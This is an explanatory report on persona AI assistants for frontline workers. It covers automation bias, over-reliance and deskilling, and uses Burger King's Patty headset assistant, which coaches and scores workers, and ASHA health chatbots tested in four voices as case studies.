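# Persona AI assistants for frontline workers: over-trust, deference and loss of skill

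## Advice, trust and skill: the basic concepts

Persona AI assistants for frontline workers are conversational computer systems that advise people while they work and have a persona, meaning a name, voice, role and manner. Frontline workers, such as nurses, caseworkers and restaurant crew, serve customers, patients or clients directly or operate equipment, usually under time pressure. The newer assistants run on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to write fluent replies to almost any question. Research on these assistants draws on human factors, an older field in which psychologists and engineers study how pilots, plant operators and others work with machines. A recurring worry in both fields is that people trust the machine more than it deserves, follow it when it is wrong, and lose the skill they would need without it or never gain that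 skill.

In an invented case, a care assistant in a nursing home is halfway through the evening medication round when a resident has trouble swallowing a tablet. Eleven more residents are waiting. She asks the AI assistant on her work phone, which her employer has named Robin and given a calm, friendly voice, whether she may crush the tablet into some yoghurt. Robin answers yes, but the box in her hand is labelled "swallow whole". The tablet is slow-release, and crushing it would deliver the whole dose at once.

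Robin is an advisory AI, a system that suggests what to do and leaves the decision to the worker. Over-trust means that the care assistant's confidence in Robin exceeds its actual reliability. Deference means that she lets its reply replace her own judgement, whether or not the reply is right. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, as she does if she crushes the tablet, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring right advice. Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output over contrary information, which here is the text on the box. Acting on the wrong reply is an error of commission. She makes an error of omission if Robin normally warns of clashes between medicines, gives no warning tonight, and she therefore misses a clash that is plain on the resident's chart.

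Her skill is a separate matter. A colleague with twenty years on the job may have known by heart which tablets to leave whole, but forgotten after two years of asking Robin. This is called deskilling, or skill atrophy. A new starter who has had Robin since her first shift may never learn this at all, which is called never-skilling.

### Advice, and automation that acts

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust, defines automation broadly, as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. This covers both an autopilot, which keeps an aircraft on course whether or not the pilot is thinking about it, and Robin, which changes nothing in the nursing home until somebody acts on its reply. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes a similar distinction within AI. A chatbot produces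 one output in answer to a query, whereas an agent carries out many steps without direct human involvement, and the person working with it becomes an approver. The paper describes "approval fatigue", in which people faced with one approval prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. An advisory system can also end up making the decisions, with no change to its software, if a worker accepts every suggestion without reading it. Her employer may still count those decisions as hers.

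Advice reaches workers in several forms, and the form affects which mistakes are likely. A worker who asks for an answer at least knows she has a question. When a system instead sends alerts unasked, workers may take the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong, which can lead to errors of omission. Workers may also ignore the alerts they do get. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) trace much neglect of automated aids to false alarms, which often arise because designers overlook how rare the condition is. If one resident in a thousand has a dangerous clash, and the system catches every clash but also raises a false alarm for one safe resident in a hundred, staff will see about ten false alarms for each true one. Live coaching gives the worker prompts while she is talking to a customer or handling equipment, so she has hardly any time to check them.

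### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. Drawing on the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, they argue that beliefs about the machine shape an attitude toward it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often don't allow it; an operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also treats over-reliance as behaviour, and gives reasons for relying on a system that have little to do with trust, such as saving time. The care assistant with eleven residents waiting may follow Robin while half doubting it.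 So a survey of how much workers trust an assistant is no substitute for a record of what they do with its advice.

Parasuraman and Riley call over-reliance "misuse" and neglect of a useful aid "disuse". They use "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's job becomes a by-product of the machine. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. For disuse, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) describe both misuse and disuse as frequent.

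This is why an employer learns so little from the share of advice that staff accept. Each piece of advice can end in one of four ways:

| | Worker follows it | Worker rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance (error of commission) | Appropriate resistance |

Suppose Robin gives 100 pieces of advice, 80 of them right, and three care assistants each accept 80. The first accepts exactly the 80 right ones. The second accepts four in five of everything, which comes to 64 right and 16 wrong. The third accepts all 20 wrong ones and 60 of the right ones. A manager's dashboard would show the same 80% for all three. In symbols, let *p* be the share of advice that is right, *a* the rate at which a worker follows right advice, and *b* the rate at which she follows wrong advice. Then

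acceptance rate = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

The two unknowns on the right can't be worked out from the one known number on the left. When *p* is 0.8, for example, the pairs (1, 0), (0.8, 0.8) and (0.75, 1) for *a* and *b* all give 0.8 on the left. Calibrated trust, in the demanding sense, means a high *a* and a low *b*, and nobody can measure it without knowing which advice was right. Whether a given pair leaves residents better off also depends on how often Robin is right and how well the worker would have done alone.

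Lee and See use calibration more loosely, to mean a match between a person's trust and the machine's capability. They also describe the specificity of trust, which is how far it tracks differences between the machine's functions, or changes in its capability from moment to moment. The second care assistant is well calibrated in this sense, since she accepts advice exactly as often as Robin is right. But her trust has no specificity, so she still accepts four-fifths of the bad advice.

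The table simplifies real work. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's output can be partly correct, or a matter of opinion. A reply might name the right medicine but the wrong dose, for example. Agreement also doesn't prove deference. A worker who already meant to crush the tablet hasn't deferred to advice to crush it, so an experimenter measuring deference has to record the worker's own answer before she sees the advice. The table also leaves out errors of omission, because they involve no advice to follow or reject. Alberdi et al. (2009) give the example of a tool that highlights targets on a radar screen. When it fails to highlight one, even an experienced operator may miss a target he would have caught without the tool.

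### Why people follow wrong advice

The term "automation bias" comes from research that included cockpit experiments in the 1990s, which used automation that was not AI in today's sense. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that over 100 experts helped guide, concludes that the bias persists with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions, so a percentage measured in one workplace may not apply to another.

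The simplest explanation is that people want to save effort. Skitka, a psychologist whose work helped to establish the term, told Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) that people like to take short cuts, and that monitoring seems pointless to someone who assumes the computer will get it right. Another explanation, from PSQH's healthcare article *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, is that people commonly believe technology is better at analysis than humans are, which can lead them to overestimate how well it performs.

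In a randomised experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, 2,784 participants did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. The finding about attitudes is weaker evidence of causation, because people who like AI may differ from others in other ways.

A persona could plausibly strengthen the belief that the machine knows better. Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models mimic experts through assertive phrasing and a confident tone, and can present fabricated content as fluently as fact. Lee and See cite earlier work in which software that used phrases like "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to dominant users, while "Perhaps you should do this" appealed to submissive ones. This earlier work is evidence about what people find acceptable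 in software, but it doesn't show whether they catch the software's mistakes.

In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that complacency, roughly a failure to monitor the machine closely enough, occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. A medication round fits this description well.

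The remaining explanation is shared responsibility. People generally put in less effort when they share a task; for example, Aviation Today reports that they make less noise cheering in a group than alone. They also put in less effort when one member of the "team" is a computer. The cheering studies can't show whether a name and a friendly voice make people see a computer as more of a teammate.

### Losing a skill, and never gaining it

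Over-reliance happens on a particular occasion, whereas loss of skill builds up over many and can happen without any wrong advice. Ibrahim and colleagues separate over-reliance from what they call overdependence, a standing pattern of letting the system replace one's own judgement and learning, and they hold that either can arise without the other. If Robin's advice were always right, it would never lead the care assistant into an error of commission, but she might still forget which tablets to leave whole because she would no longer have any reason to remember.

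Loss of skill is also different from doing worse while using the aid. Someone who follows a wrong reply from the aid may still know the right answer an hour later without it. Researchers can detect worse performance during use in an afternoon, by comparing decisions made with and without the aid on similar cases.

To test for deskilling, researchers measure how well skilled workers perform without the aid, let them use it for long enough that an unpractised skill could fade, and then measure their unaided performance again. They also need a comparison group that works without the aid over the same period. Otherwise, a drop in performance caused by harder cases or tiredness could be mistaken for lost skill.

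A study of never-skilling starts with beginners, ideally assigned at random to train with or without the aid, and tests everyone without it. The study must last long enough for the group training without the aid to learn something. If neither group has acquired the skill, equal scores don't show whether the aid hinders learning.

Few mainstream AI researchers seem to be running such tests. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) report a keyword search of titles and abstracts from leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025, which found no papers on deskilling. A keyword search can miss work that uses other terms, and theirs did not cover medical or human-factors journals. But Bengio and colleagues also report a shortage of long-term studies, particularly of sustained chatbot use.

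### Bainbridge's argument and the opposing view

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument about automation and skill in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial process plants. She wrote that designers tend to regard human operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can. Operators keep the tasks that designers could not automate, and must also take over when the automatic system fails. Something is probably wrong with the plant at that point, so operators need to be more skilled and less busy than average.

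Automation also takes away the operator's practice. Physical skills decay without use, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use. A formerly experienced operator who has been watching the machine instead of running it may now be inexperienced. He also lacks a current feel for the process, which manual operators valued enough to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over. In Bainbridge's account, classroom teaching is a poor substitute because this sort of knowledge develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may therefore need the most spending on human training.

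Most of this concerns machines that act, and Bainbridge wrote only a short passage about machines that advise. She argued that an operator who follows a computer's advice "is getting no practice in being 'intelligent'" and reacts more slowly, and in a less integrated way, than one who can work out the actions himself. She reasoned from studies of skill, memory and attention, and did not measure the same operators before and after automation. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) uses case studies from three domains to look for places where the ironies persist. Mitchell and colleagues apply the ironies to AI agents and warn that beginners may never develop the foundations of expertise.

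People who hold the opposing view say that expertise is scarce and held by a few long-serving staff, and that new workers often have nobody to ask. They argue that an AI adviser gives these workers the best colleague's knowledge when they need it, so the fair comparison is with a care assistant who guesses, not an expert whose skills are well practised. They add that advice can also teach when it comes with a reason, because the worker learns from a real case.

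Some older evidence favours automation. Bainbridge cited a study in which pilots reported planning more during aircraft emergencies with an autopilot on, presumably because it freed them to think about other things. Some skills may also not be worth keeping. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that becoming slower at mental arithmetic because of calculators matters less, since the tool is highly reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. They argue that this does not apply to language models, which are not yet reliably correct across the reasoning and judgement that people hand over to them.

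Bainbridge's side can accept that a beginner does better tonight with Robin than alone. The two sides disagree about whether following advice counts as practice, and about how often a hard case will come up when the adviser is absent or wrong. Both could be right about the same nursing home, where a new starter might improve while a twenty-year veteran gets worse. The home's average would then depend on how many of each it employs.

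## Burger King's Patty: a named assistant in workers' headsets

Patty is a voice assistant that talks to Burger King workers through the headsets they wear to take drive-through orders. The chain publicised it in February 2026, when about 500 of its US restaurants were trying it. Like the invented Robin, it has a name, a voice and a friendly manner, but it also listens to workers while they serve customers. Public information about it comes from the company, journalists and a few workers, and nobody appears to have published an experiment on it.

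Patty runs on a customised OpenAI model, according to Fast Company's *Meet ‘Patty,’ Burger King’s new AI assistant that lives in employees’ headsets* (2026). Thibault Roux, Burger King's chief digital officer, told the magazine that the company could later switch to another supplier's model. The switch might change how often Patty's answers are right while its name and voice stayed the same. Workers who had learned when to doubt Patty would then have to learn again, perhaps without knowing that the model had changed.

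Patty is the conversational part of BK Assistant, a wider platform with web and app versions that draws on tills, kitchen equipment, stock records, digital orders and drive-through conversations. The platform seems to be about a year older than the publicity for the headsets. PYMNTS's *Burger King AI Assistant Frees Managers From Back-Office Tasks* covers a press release dated Thursday 27 February, a weekday and date that match 2025. The release advertised operational guidelines, inventory management and "compliance tracking", which could cover anything from fridge temperatures to staff conduct.

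### A manual, a coach and an observer

Patty's simplest job is to replace the instruction manual. A worker presses a button on the side of the headset, asks a question and hears the answer. Mint's article *Burger King* gives two examples: how many strips of bacon go on a Maple Bourbon BBQ Whopper, and how to clean the shake machine. The worker can get these answers without leaving the grill, but she doesn't see the written instructions, so unless she already knows the recipe, she has nothing to check the answer against.

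Durbin (2026), in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*, reports that Patty alerts the manager without being asked when the drink machine is low on Diet Coke, or when a customer scans a code to complain about a messy bathroom. BK Assistant can also act as well as advise. If an ingredient runs out, workers can tell Patty to take the affected items off the digital menus. Roux said that the whole system, including the kiosks and the drive-through menu board, drops a sold-out item within 15 minutes.

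Patty coaches the crew by encouraging them. *Burger King's New AI Assistant Is Designed to Be Helpful*, by Sherry, describes a company video in which Patty congratulates the team and says they are one order away from their "upsell goal" for selling customers extra items. In another scene, a manager asks whether anything needs her attention, and Patty tells her that the team's friendliness scores are the highest this week and that the Diet Coke is running low.

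Those scores depend on Patty listening as workers serve customers. Burger King told NBC News that the system starts listening when a customer's car pulls up and stops when it drives away, according to NACS's *Burger King Tests AI Agent to Coach Workers* (2026). It picks out phrases such as "welcome", "please" and "thank you" without the worker pressing a button, and managers can see the results. A worker might ask Patty about bacon and a minute later greet a customer while the same system counts her polite phrases.

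Workers can consult a reference book without being assessed, or ask a human coach who can keep their questions private. Patty uses the same name and voice to help workers and to monitor them, which makes it hard for them to tell which of their words reach the manager. They may know that Patty analyses their greetings, but not whether anyone can see that they asked the same recipe question three times in a week. None of the reports on Patty makes this clear.

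### How far the pilot had spread by the end of 2026

The early reports all give a figure of roughly 500 restaurants but differ on what was to follow. Durbin wrote that BK Assistant would be available to all US restaurants later in the year. NACS and Deseret News reported a narrower plan to make the web and app versions available nationwide by year-end. Fast Company expected Patty itself to reach the rest of the chain's US restaurants by then, and The Jerusalem Post gave a target of 7,000 North American locations.

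If Burger King promised the app to everyone, and some reporters treated the app, the platform and the headset voice as one product, that would explain much of this disagreement. An app can also be "available" to a restaurant that never uses it.

Later coverage doesn't show that the national rollout of the headset voice took place. In September, Entrepreneur's *Burger King Is Rethinking AI Drive-Thrus* described Patty as an assistant the chain uses to coach staff. In November, Lautier's *Burger King note ses employés avec une IA* still described a test in 500 restaurants, though Lautier may have been repeating the February figure. He also reported that Burger King workers in Oakland, California, had pledged to strike if Patty came to their workplace, so it evidently hadn't reached them. It is safest to say that, by the end of 2026, Patty had been piloted in about 500 restaurants and Burger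 King had not publicly confirmed a wider rollout of the headset voice.

Patty is separate from Burger King's trial of AI that takes customers' orders. That trial covered 50 to 70 restaurants in September, and the company was building a way for customers to choose a human instead.

### What the company says and what workers describe

Burger King has said since February that Patty is a coaching tool. "It's not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts," it told Durbin, and it called the key words one of many signals that help managers understand service patterns. A spokesperson told Sherry that some pilot restaurants had "explored" using aggregated keywords. According to Restaurant India's *Burger King Pilots BK Assistant AI at 500 US Restaurants*, the company also said the system is not intended to "record conversations or evaluate individual employees".

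Entrepreneur's *Fast Food Giant Is Using AI* already gave a different picture in February, reporting that Patty generates a politeness score for each interaction and that managers can see it. In November, *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers' Every Move*, an investigation by Waite (2026) for the news outlet Capital & Main, gave much more detail. According to Lautier's summary of the testimony and screenshots, each drive-through conversation received one score for friendliness and another for upselling. Managers could replay a transaction and read its transcript, and a screen in the restaurant displayed everyone's scores. An enthusiastic "Good morning!" earned a green box. An "um", slack pronunciation or asking the customer to hold turned the box red. Managers repeatedly brought up a friendliness target of 70%, and workers with the lowest scores said they had lost hours on the rota.

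The fullest account comes from Dante Vasquez, who worked the drive-through in Niagara Falls and resigned in August. His experience can't establish what managers did in other restaurants, but the screenshots and the testimony are hard to reconcile with a system that doesn't score individuals. Head office may have wanted a figure for each restaurant, and some managers may have used the more detailed data behind it. Restaurant and individual scores also differ less than they seem to, because the software can only work out a restaurant's friendliness from individual conversations. If one person works the speaker for a whole shift, the restaurant's score for that shift is also that person's score.

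Vasquez also alleged that the tool penalised his Black colleagues more often for an "inappropriate tone". EPIC, a US privacy organisation, described this risk as pseudoscience applied to accents and voices. Burger King replied that it had never heard of such cases and that the functions were for celebrating good service. An allegation from one restaurant is weak evidence of a general bias, and testing for one would require comparing the tool's scores with independent ratings of the same recordings. Before his allegation, eWeek's *Burger King’s New AI Assistant Guides Staff, Tracks Politeness* (2026) had reported doubts about whether speech recognition can fairly interpret tone, context and regional speech.

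Supporters of the tool argue, reasonably, that quick answers could help with training and consistency in an industry with high staff turnover, according to Food On Demand, a restaurant trade publication. eWeek adds that call centres and drive-throughs have long recorded conversations for training. Patty increases the amount of listening, since a supervisor can review only a few recordings a week and software can assess them all.

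### Following the prompts without believing in them

Vasquez learned to score well by imitating a machine, so consistently that colleagues nicknamed him Gemini, after Google's AI model, and customers asked whether he was a robot. He called the experience mentally degrading. The company later added a measure of vocal warmth, but he never understood how the system calculated it. He did what the scoring rewarded even though he thought poorly of it, which is an example of reliance without trust.

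His behaviour makes sense when the assistant giving advice also reports to the boss. Suppose a worker can tell that the driver at the speaker is in a hurry and doesn't want the full greeting. If she skips it and is right, the driver is slightly happier, but nobody records that. Her box may still turn red, and workers say enough red boxes could lead to fewer hours. She will give the greeting whether or not she thinks it is good advice, because her pay depends on her score.

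This habit might spread to the questions she asks Patty. A worker who suspects that a recipe answer is wrong could follow it anyway, since "Patty told me" is a good defence if a customer complains. Another might stop asking and guess instead, in case her questions make her look incompetent, and so miss advice that would have been right. Fear of the manager explains both the over-reliance and the silence. No published account of Patty documents either pattern, and a record of accepted answers could not show whether a worker was convinced or frightened.

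Scoring workers for friendliness may also put customers off. Chakri Somisetti, Burger King's vice-president of brand technologies, told an industry conference that some customers drive away from the AI ordering trial because they "don't want to talk to a bot". If scoring teaches workers to sound like bots, the same customers may dislike that too. This is a guess based on one executive's account, but Burger King could check it by comparing friendliness scores with what customers say about the same visits.

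### Which skills matter when the headset goes quiet

Patty's headsets depend on a cloud connection, so an internet outage during the lunch rush could cut off both the recipe answers and the stock alerts. The crew would then have to rely on what they already know.

Patty most obviously replaces recipe recall, which is probably the least worrying skill to lose for most of the menu. People who make the same burger all day will remember the recipe, even if they asked Patty for it in their first week. They are more likely to forget limited-time items, but a printed card can cover those. Each shift also needs only one person who remembers. High turnover makes never-skilling, where workers never learn the skill at all, a likelier problem than forgetting, since a restaurant staffed mostly by recent starters may have nobody who learned the menu without Patty. Cleaning instructions deserve more care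 than the number of bacon strips on a burger, because a missed step in cleaning a shake machine could make customers ill, and nobody would notice the mistake by looking at the shake.

A crew used to Patty's alerts may make an error of omission, missing a fault because no alert came. A total breakdown is safer in one respect than a single failed sensor, because everyone notices it and starts checking by hand. The skills worth keeping are routinely checking stock and equipment, and understanding the machines well enough to tell an empty syrup box from a broken pump.

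Patty can't take over dealing with customers, and an equipment breakdown makes that work harder. Someone has to explain that the shakes are off, calm the driver who has waited ten minutes and decide when to offer a replacement. A worker practises these skills only if she can vary what she says. If asking a customer to wait lowers her score, she may avoid it even when the kitchen is behind and it is the honest thing to do. But a reminder to say "welcome" may help a shy new starter, who might say it unprompted after a few weeks. Which effect is more common is an empirical question, and probably the most important one about Patty, because every worker at the speaker needs this skill and can't rely on a colleague for it.

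### Similar tools, and the figures nobody has published

Other restaurant chains have tools that do part of what Patty does. *Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons* (Wilkins, 2026) describes Drivosity, an app that scores many Domino's delivery drivers from 1 to 100 on each trip. Managers reprimand drivers who score below 85, and too many low scores can lock a driver out of the app and out of work. Yum Brands, which owns Taco Bell and KFC, has a system that monitors kitchen staff for spillage and efficiency. Alexandra Mateescu, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Fast Company that fast-food companies treat their workers as "guinea pigs". Drivosity and the Yum system are comparable with Patty only in that they monitor workers, since neither is a conversational adviser in Wilkins's account.

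McDonald's voice assistant, Archy, takes orders from customers. Stevens (2026), in *The AI drive-thru wars aren't really about your order*, reports a claimed accuracy above 90%. Customers can check such a claim to some extent, because they know what they ordered. They also publicise failures. Taco Bell scaled back its AI ordering plans after people exposed weaknesses with requests such as 18,000 cups of water. Patty speaks to one worker through a headset, so customers don't hear its wrong answers. If a wrong answer affects customers at all, they get a badly made burger and will blame the cook.

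Burger King does not appear to have published an accuracy figure for Patty's answers. Even a small error rate could matter at this scale. To use invented numbers, if workers at each of 500 restaurants asked 20 questions a day and 2% of the answers were wrong, Patty would give 200 wrong answers a day. The harm would depend on how many of those answers concerned cleaning rather than bacon, and on how often workers noticed and ignored them, for which no figure has been published either.

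Sales figures reveal little about Patty, and even less about what workers have learned, because Burger King was changing so much else at the same time. Restaurant Brands International (2026), the chain's owner, reported that Burger King's US same-store sales rose 8.5% in the second quarter. Its executive chairman credited several years of better operations, cooking, marketing, restaurants and franchisees.

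Burger King also hasn't published any measure of how crews perform without the tool. The pilot was a good chance to test for never-skilling, since hundreds of restaurants had Patty and many others did not. The company could have asked new starters in both groups to make an unfamiliar burger from memory, find a fault and handle an annoyed customer. It could also have given some restaurants the same answers in a plain voice with no name, to test whether the name Patty makes any difference.

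## Indian community health workers and four chatbot voices

In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025) showed frontline workers advice in a plain voice and in three others, which is close to the test that Burger King has not run. The workers were Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), the community health workers of rural India. The roughly one million ASHAs are all local women. They visit pregnant women and new mothers, keep track of vaccinations, hand out contraceptives and medicines, and counsel families who may not want the care on offer.

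An ASHA has good reasons to want a phone assistant that answers questions. Her basic training lasts 23 days, according to Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India’s frontline health workers*. Her supervisor, an auxiliary nurse-midwife with 18 months of training, covers several villages and may see her once a week. Asking can also be humiliating. One ASHA told Wadhwa and her co-authors that her supervisor had scolded her in front of 15 colleagues for typing 1,000 vaccine vials into a record instead of 100. After that, she stopped asking about her mistakes.

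### ASHABot in daily use

Some ASHAs already have such a tool. ASHABot is a WhatsApp chatbot that Khushi Baby, an Indian health nonprofit, built with technology from Microsoft Research. It searches government manuals and similar documents, and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, writes an answer from the results. If the search finds nothing, the bot replies "I don't know" and sends the question to a group of nurse-midwives. On WhatsApp the bot is called ASHA Saheli (*saheli* is Hindi for a female friend).

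In *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues (2024) followed 20 ASHAs who had access to the bot for 107 days. The ASHAs sent 1,761 messages in total, but one of them sent 555 and two sent none. Nearly 60% of the messages were taps on follow-up questions the bot had suggested. The nurse-midwives who served as human back-up reached a consensus on only 19 of the 264 questions sent to them, and ASHAs waited more than two days on average for the result.

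The ASHAs began by testing the bot with questions they could already answer, and they checked doubtful replies with a nurse-midwife, a doctor or a handbook. The replies proved correct, so they checked less and less. They said that if the bot and a nurse-midwife disagreed, they would lean towards the bot. Its welcome messages mentioned the state health ministry, and one ASHA explained that "whatever the government says is correct".

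It is hard to tell whether this was over-trust. In a pilot, Khushi Baby's field staff found nine inaccurate replies among 299 that contained an answer. At that rate, the 1,348 clinical answers the bot gave the ASHAs would have included about 40 mistakes, though probably fewer, since the team had corrected some faults before the launch. Yet 17 of the 18 ASHAs whom Ramjee and colleagues interviewed had noticed no inconsistencies. The other had noticed two, and the bot was right both times. It had advised taking iron tablets in the morning on an empty stomach, but she believed in taking them at night after food. Her nurse-midwife agreed with her, and she kept to that. So the only documented mistakes in using the bot are cases of under-reliance, and the ASHAs seem not to have remarked on any wrong answers. The researchers interviewed only women who had asked at least ten questions, which leaves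 out anyone who gave up on the bot early.

The ASHAs also felt they were learning. One said she could now answer trainers' questions at monthly meetings, but nobody tested what she knew without the phone.

A worker's trust in the bot can pass to her patients. One ASHA showed two hesitant women the bot's reply about a contraceptive injection, and both came for the injection the next morning. Microsoft describes workers playing voice replies aloud to patients, sometimes with the same result. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) would not count this as proof of good counselling. Their study of how ASHAs talk about family planning, *We Are Tired of Explaining*, treats an informed refusal as a legitimate outcome too, so what matters is whether the woman understood her options and decided for herself.

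According to Microsoft's *Lessons from deploying HealthBots with experts-in-the-loop*, more than 11,000 ASHAs have since used the bot, and it has answered more than 50,000 questions. That is an average of about five questions each, so most of these women are unlikely to have come to depend on it.

### Four ways to give the same answer

Wadhwa and colleagues did fieldwork in August 2024 with 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan, who had an average of 15 years' experience. None had used a chatbot built on a large language model. Each sat alone with a researcher and looked at pictures of WhatsApp exchanges instead of using a live chatbot, because a live one might have worded its answers differently for different people.

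The four bots differed in name, display picture and manner. When an ASHA asked when to give the BCG vaccine, which protects against tuberculosis, the neutral bot gave the schedule beside a picture of a robot. The majority voice replied that "84% ASHAs in your block" (a local administrative area) give it at birth. The peer-story voice relayed what Radhika, a nearby ASHA, had said. The official voice displayed the state health department's emblem and began its answer with "As per Health Department guidelines". In a pilot, five other ASHAs correctly described who seemed to be speaking through each of the last three bots.

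In the first tasks, which tested preference, each worker chose between two of the bots and then between the other two, so each bot appeared in 61 choices. Workers chose the peer-story voice 53 times, the majority voice 36, the neutral voice 22 and the official voice 11. In a statistical model that puts all four on one scale, the peer-story voice's odds of being chosen were 7.4 times the neutral voice's (95% interval roughly 3 to 18).

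Each worker then completed four trust tasks. In each, she read a question and a bot's reply, and said whether she would follow the advice. About half the replies were wrong. Two tasks were low-ambiguity, meaning that the official protocol gives a clear answer, as it does for vaccination dates and breastfeeding. The other two were high-ambiguity, meaning that a protocol exists but conflicts with village life.

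The table shows how often workers followed each voice. The counts are the whole numbers that fit the percentages Wadhwa and colleagues report. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals calculated from those counts using Wilson's method, a standard formula for small samples.

| Voice | Low ambiguity, right advice | Low ambiguity, wrong advice | High ambiguity, right advice | High ambiguity, wrong advice |
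|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 9 of 11: 82% (52–95) | 10 of 18: 56% (34–75) | 12 of 14: 86% (60–96) | 8 of 15: 53% (30–75) |
| Majority | 13 of 15: 87% (62–96) | 8 of 14: 57% (33–79) | 10 of 14: 71% (45–88) | 12 of 15: 80% (55–93) |
| Peer story | 9 of 12: 75% (47–91) | 18 of 20: 90% (70–97) | 15 of 16: 94% (72–99) | 16 of 16: 100% (81–100) |
| Official | 19 of 21: 90% (71–97) | 1 of 11: 9% (2–38) | 16 of 18: 89% (67–97) | 1 of 14: 7% (1–31) |

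Workers followed right advice at broadly similar rates from all four voices, but how often they accepted wrong advice depended on the voice. Across both kinds of scenario, they accepted 34 of 36 wrong answers from the peer-story voice, which they liked most, and 2 of 25 from the official voice, which they liked least. They were best at telling right advice from wrong when it came from the official voice.

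The peer-story voice also had the highest overall acceptance in both kinds of scenario, and the official voice had the lowest. A manager who chose a voice based on uptake or workers' preferences would therefore have picked the worst of the four for catching errors.

The interviews offer an explanation. One worker said that when the friendly bot confirmed something she did every day, it was "just a quick yes". Another read a false claim in the peer-story voice that a child who misses the measles-rubella vaccine at nine months should not have it later. She had never heard this before, but the bot attributed it to a colleague, and she took it for new guidance she had missed. A third said that with the official voice she already knew the answer but "slowed down and compared", and so saw the mistake. Workers followed 35 of the official voice's 39 right answers, so its stiff wording did not merely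 put them off.

### One dilemma in each voice

In the clearest example from the high-ambiguity tasks, a woman wants to give birth in a hospital or clinic, which Indian health workers call institutional delivery, but her family resists. According to the training materials, the ASHA should keep counselling the family.

The neutral bot's right answer is to keep counselling, and its wrong answer is to stop if the family does not agree. In the majority voice, the worker reads either that 81% of ASHAs in her block keep counselling or that 81% accept the family's decision. In the peer-story voice, she reads either that an ASHA at her own health centre counselled the family firmly or that this ASHA met resistance and stopped. In the official voice, she reads either that the state guidelines call for firm counselling or that they forbid insisting.

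The four bots' messages differ in informational content, although Wadhwa and colleagues describe them as differing only in framing. The statement that "81% of ASHAs" do something is a claim about local practice and, if true, is evidence. A worker may infer from it that persisting tends to fail locally or makes families hostile. She may also infer something about the rule itself. Suppose that practice in her block matches the protocol on nine questions out of ten. If she is evenly torn between persisting and stopping, learning that most of her colleagues stop should make her 90% confident that stopping is correct. If she began 95% sure that she should persist, she should still favour persisting, at about 68%. Neither calculation depends on tone of voice. This reasoning would also lead workers to follow a false majority more often when they are unsure. Acceptance of the majority voice's wrong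 advice did rise from 57% to 80% between the two kinds of scenario, though with so few answers the rise could be chance.

The peer's story has a similar problem. It isn't strictly advice, and the version that counts as wrong is believable, since some ASHA at the health centre has surely given up on a stubborn family. Nothing in the worker's training contradicts it. But the wrong official message makes a false claim about guidelines she has studied, so she can check it against what she learned. This difference alone could produce much of the gap between 34 of 36 and 2 of 25.

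This can't be the full explanation, because the neutral bot's wrong answers contradicted the same training and workers still accepted 18 of 33 of them. Mentioning the health department seems to have prompted workers to recall what they had learned. One said the formal reply reminded her of her training days. But the effect could come from naming the source rather than from the formal tone. To separate the two, an experiment would need a chatty message that cites the guidelines and a formal one that cites Radhika. It would also need to account for length, since one worker complained about the official bot's long paragraphs.

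The "wrong" answer here may not always be wrong. An ASHA told the researchers that some families are too aggressive to push. Wadhwa and colleagues argue that trusting a peer on what is feasible is usually sensible, but becomes dangerous when software talks like a peer without being answerable to anyone in the village. Their high-ambiguity figures therefore measure departure from protocol, which will sometimes be good judgement. The low-ambiguity figures don't have this problem, and they show the same gap between the peer-story and official voices.

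### How far to trust the figures

Most of the intervals are wide because each cell of the table has only 11 to 21 answers. Even so, the difference between the peer-story and official voices on wrong advice is far too large to be explained by chance. The evidence for differences from the neutral bot is weaker. In the low-ambiguity tasks, the peer-story voice raised acceptance of wrong advice (p = 0.025) and the official voice lowered it (p = 0.030). These results are moderate evidence, given that the study makes several such comparisons. The official voice also improved workers' ability to tell right from wrong advice (p = 0.040). The peer-story voice appeared to reduce that ability, but the result was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.095).

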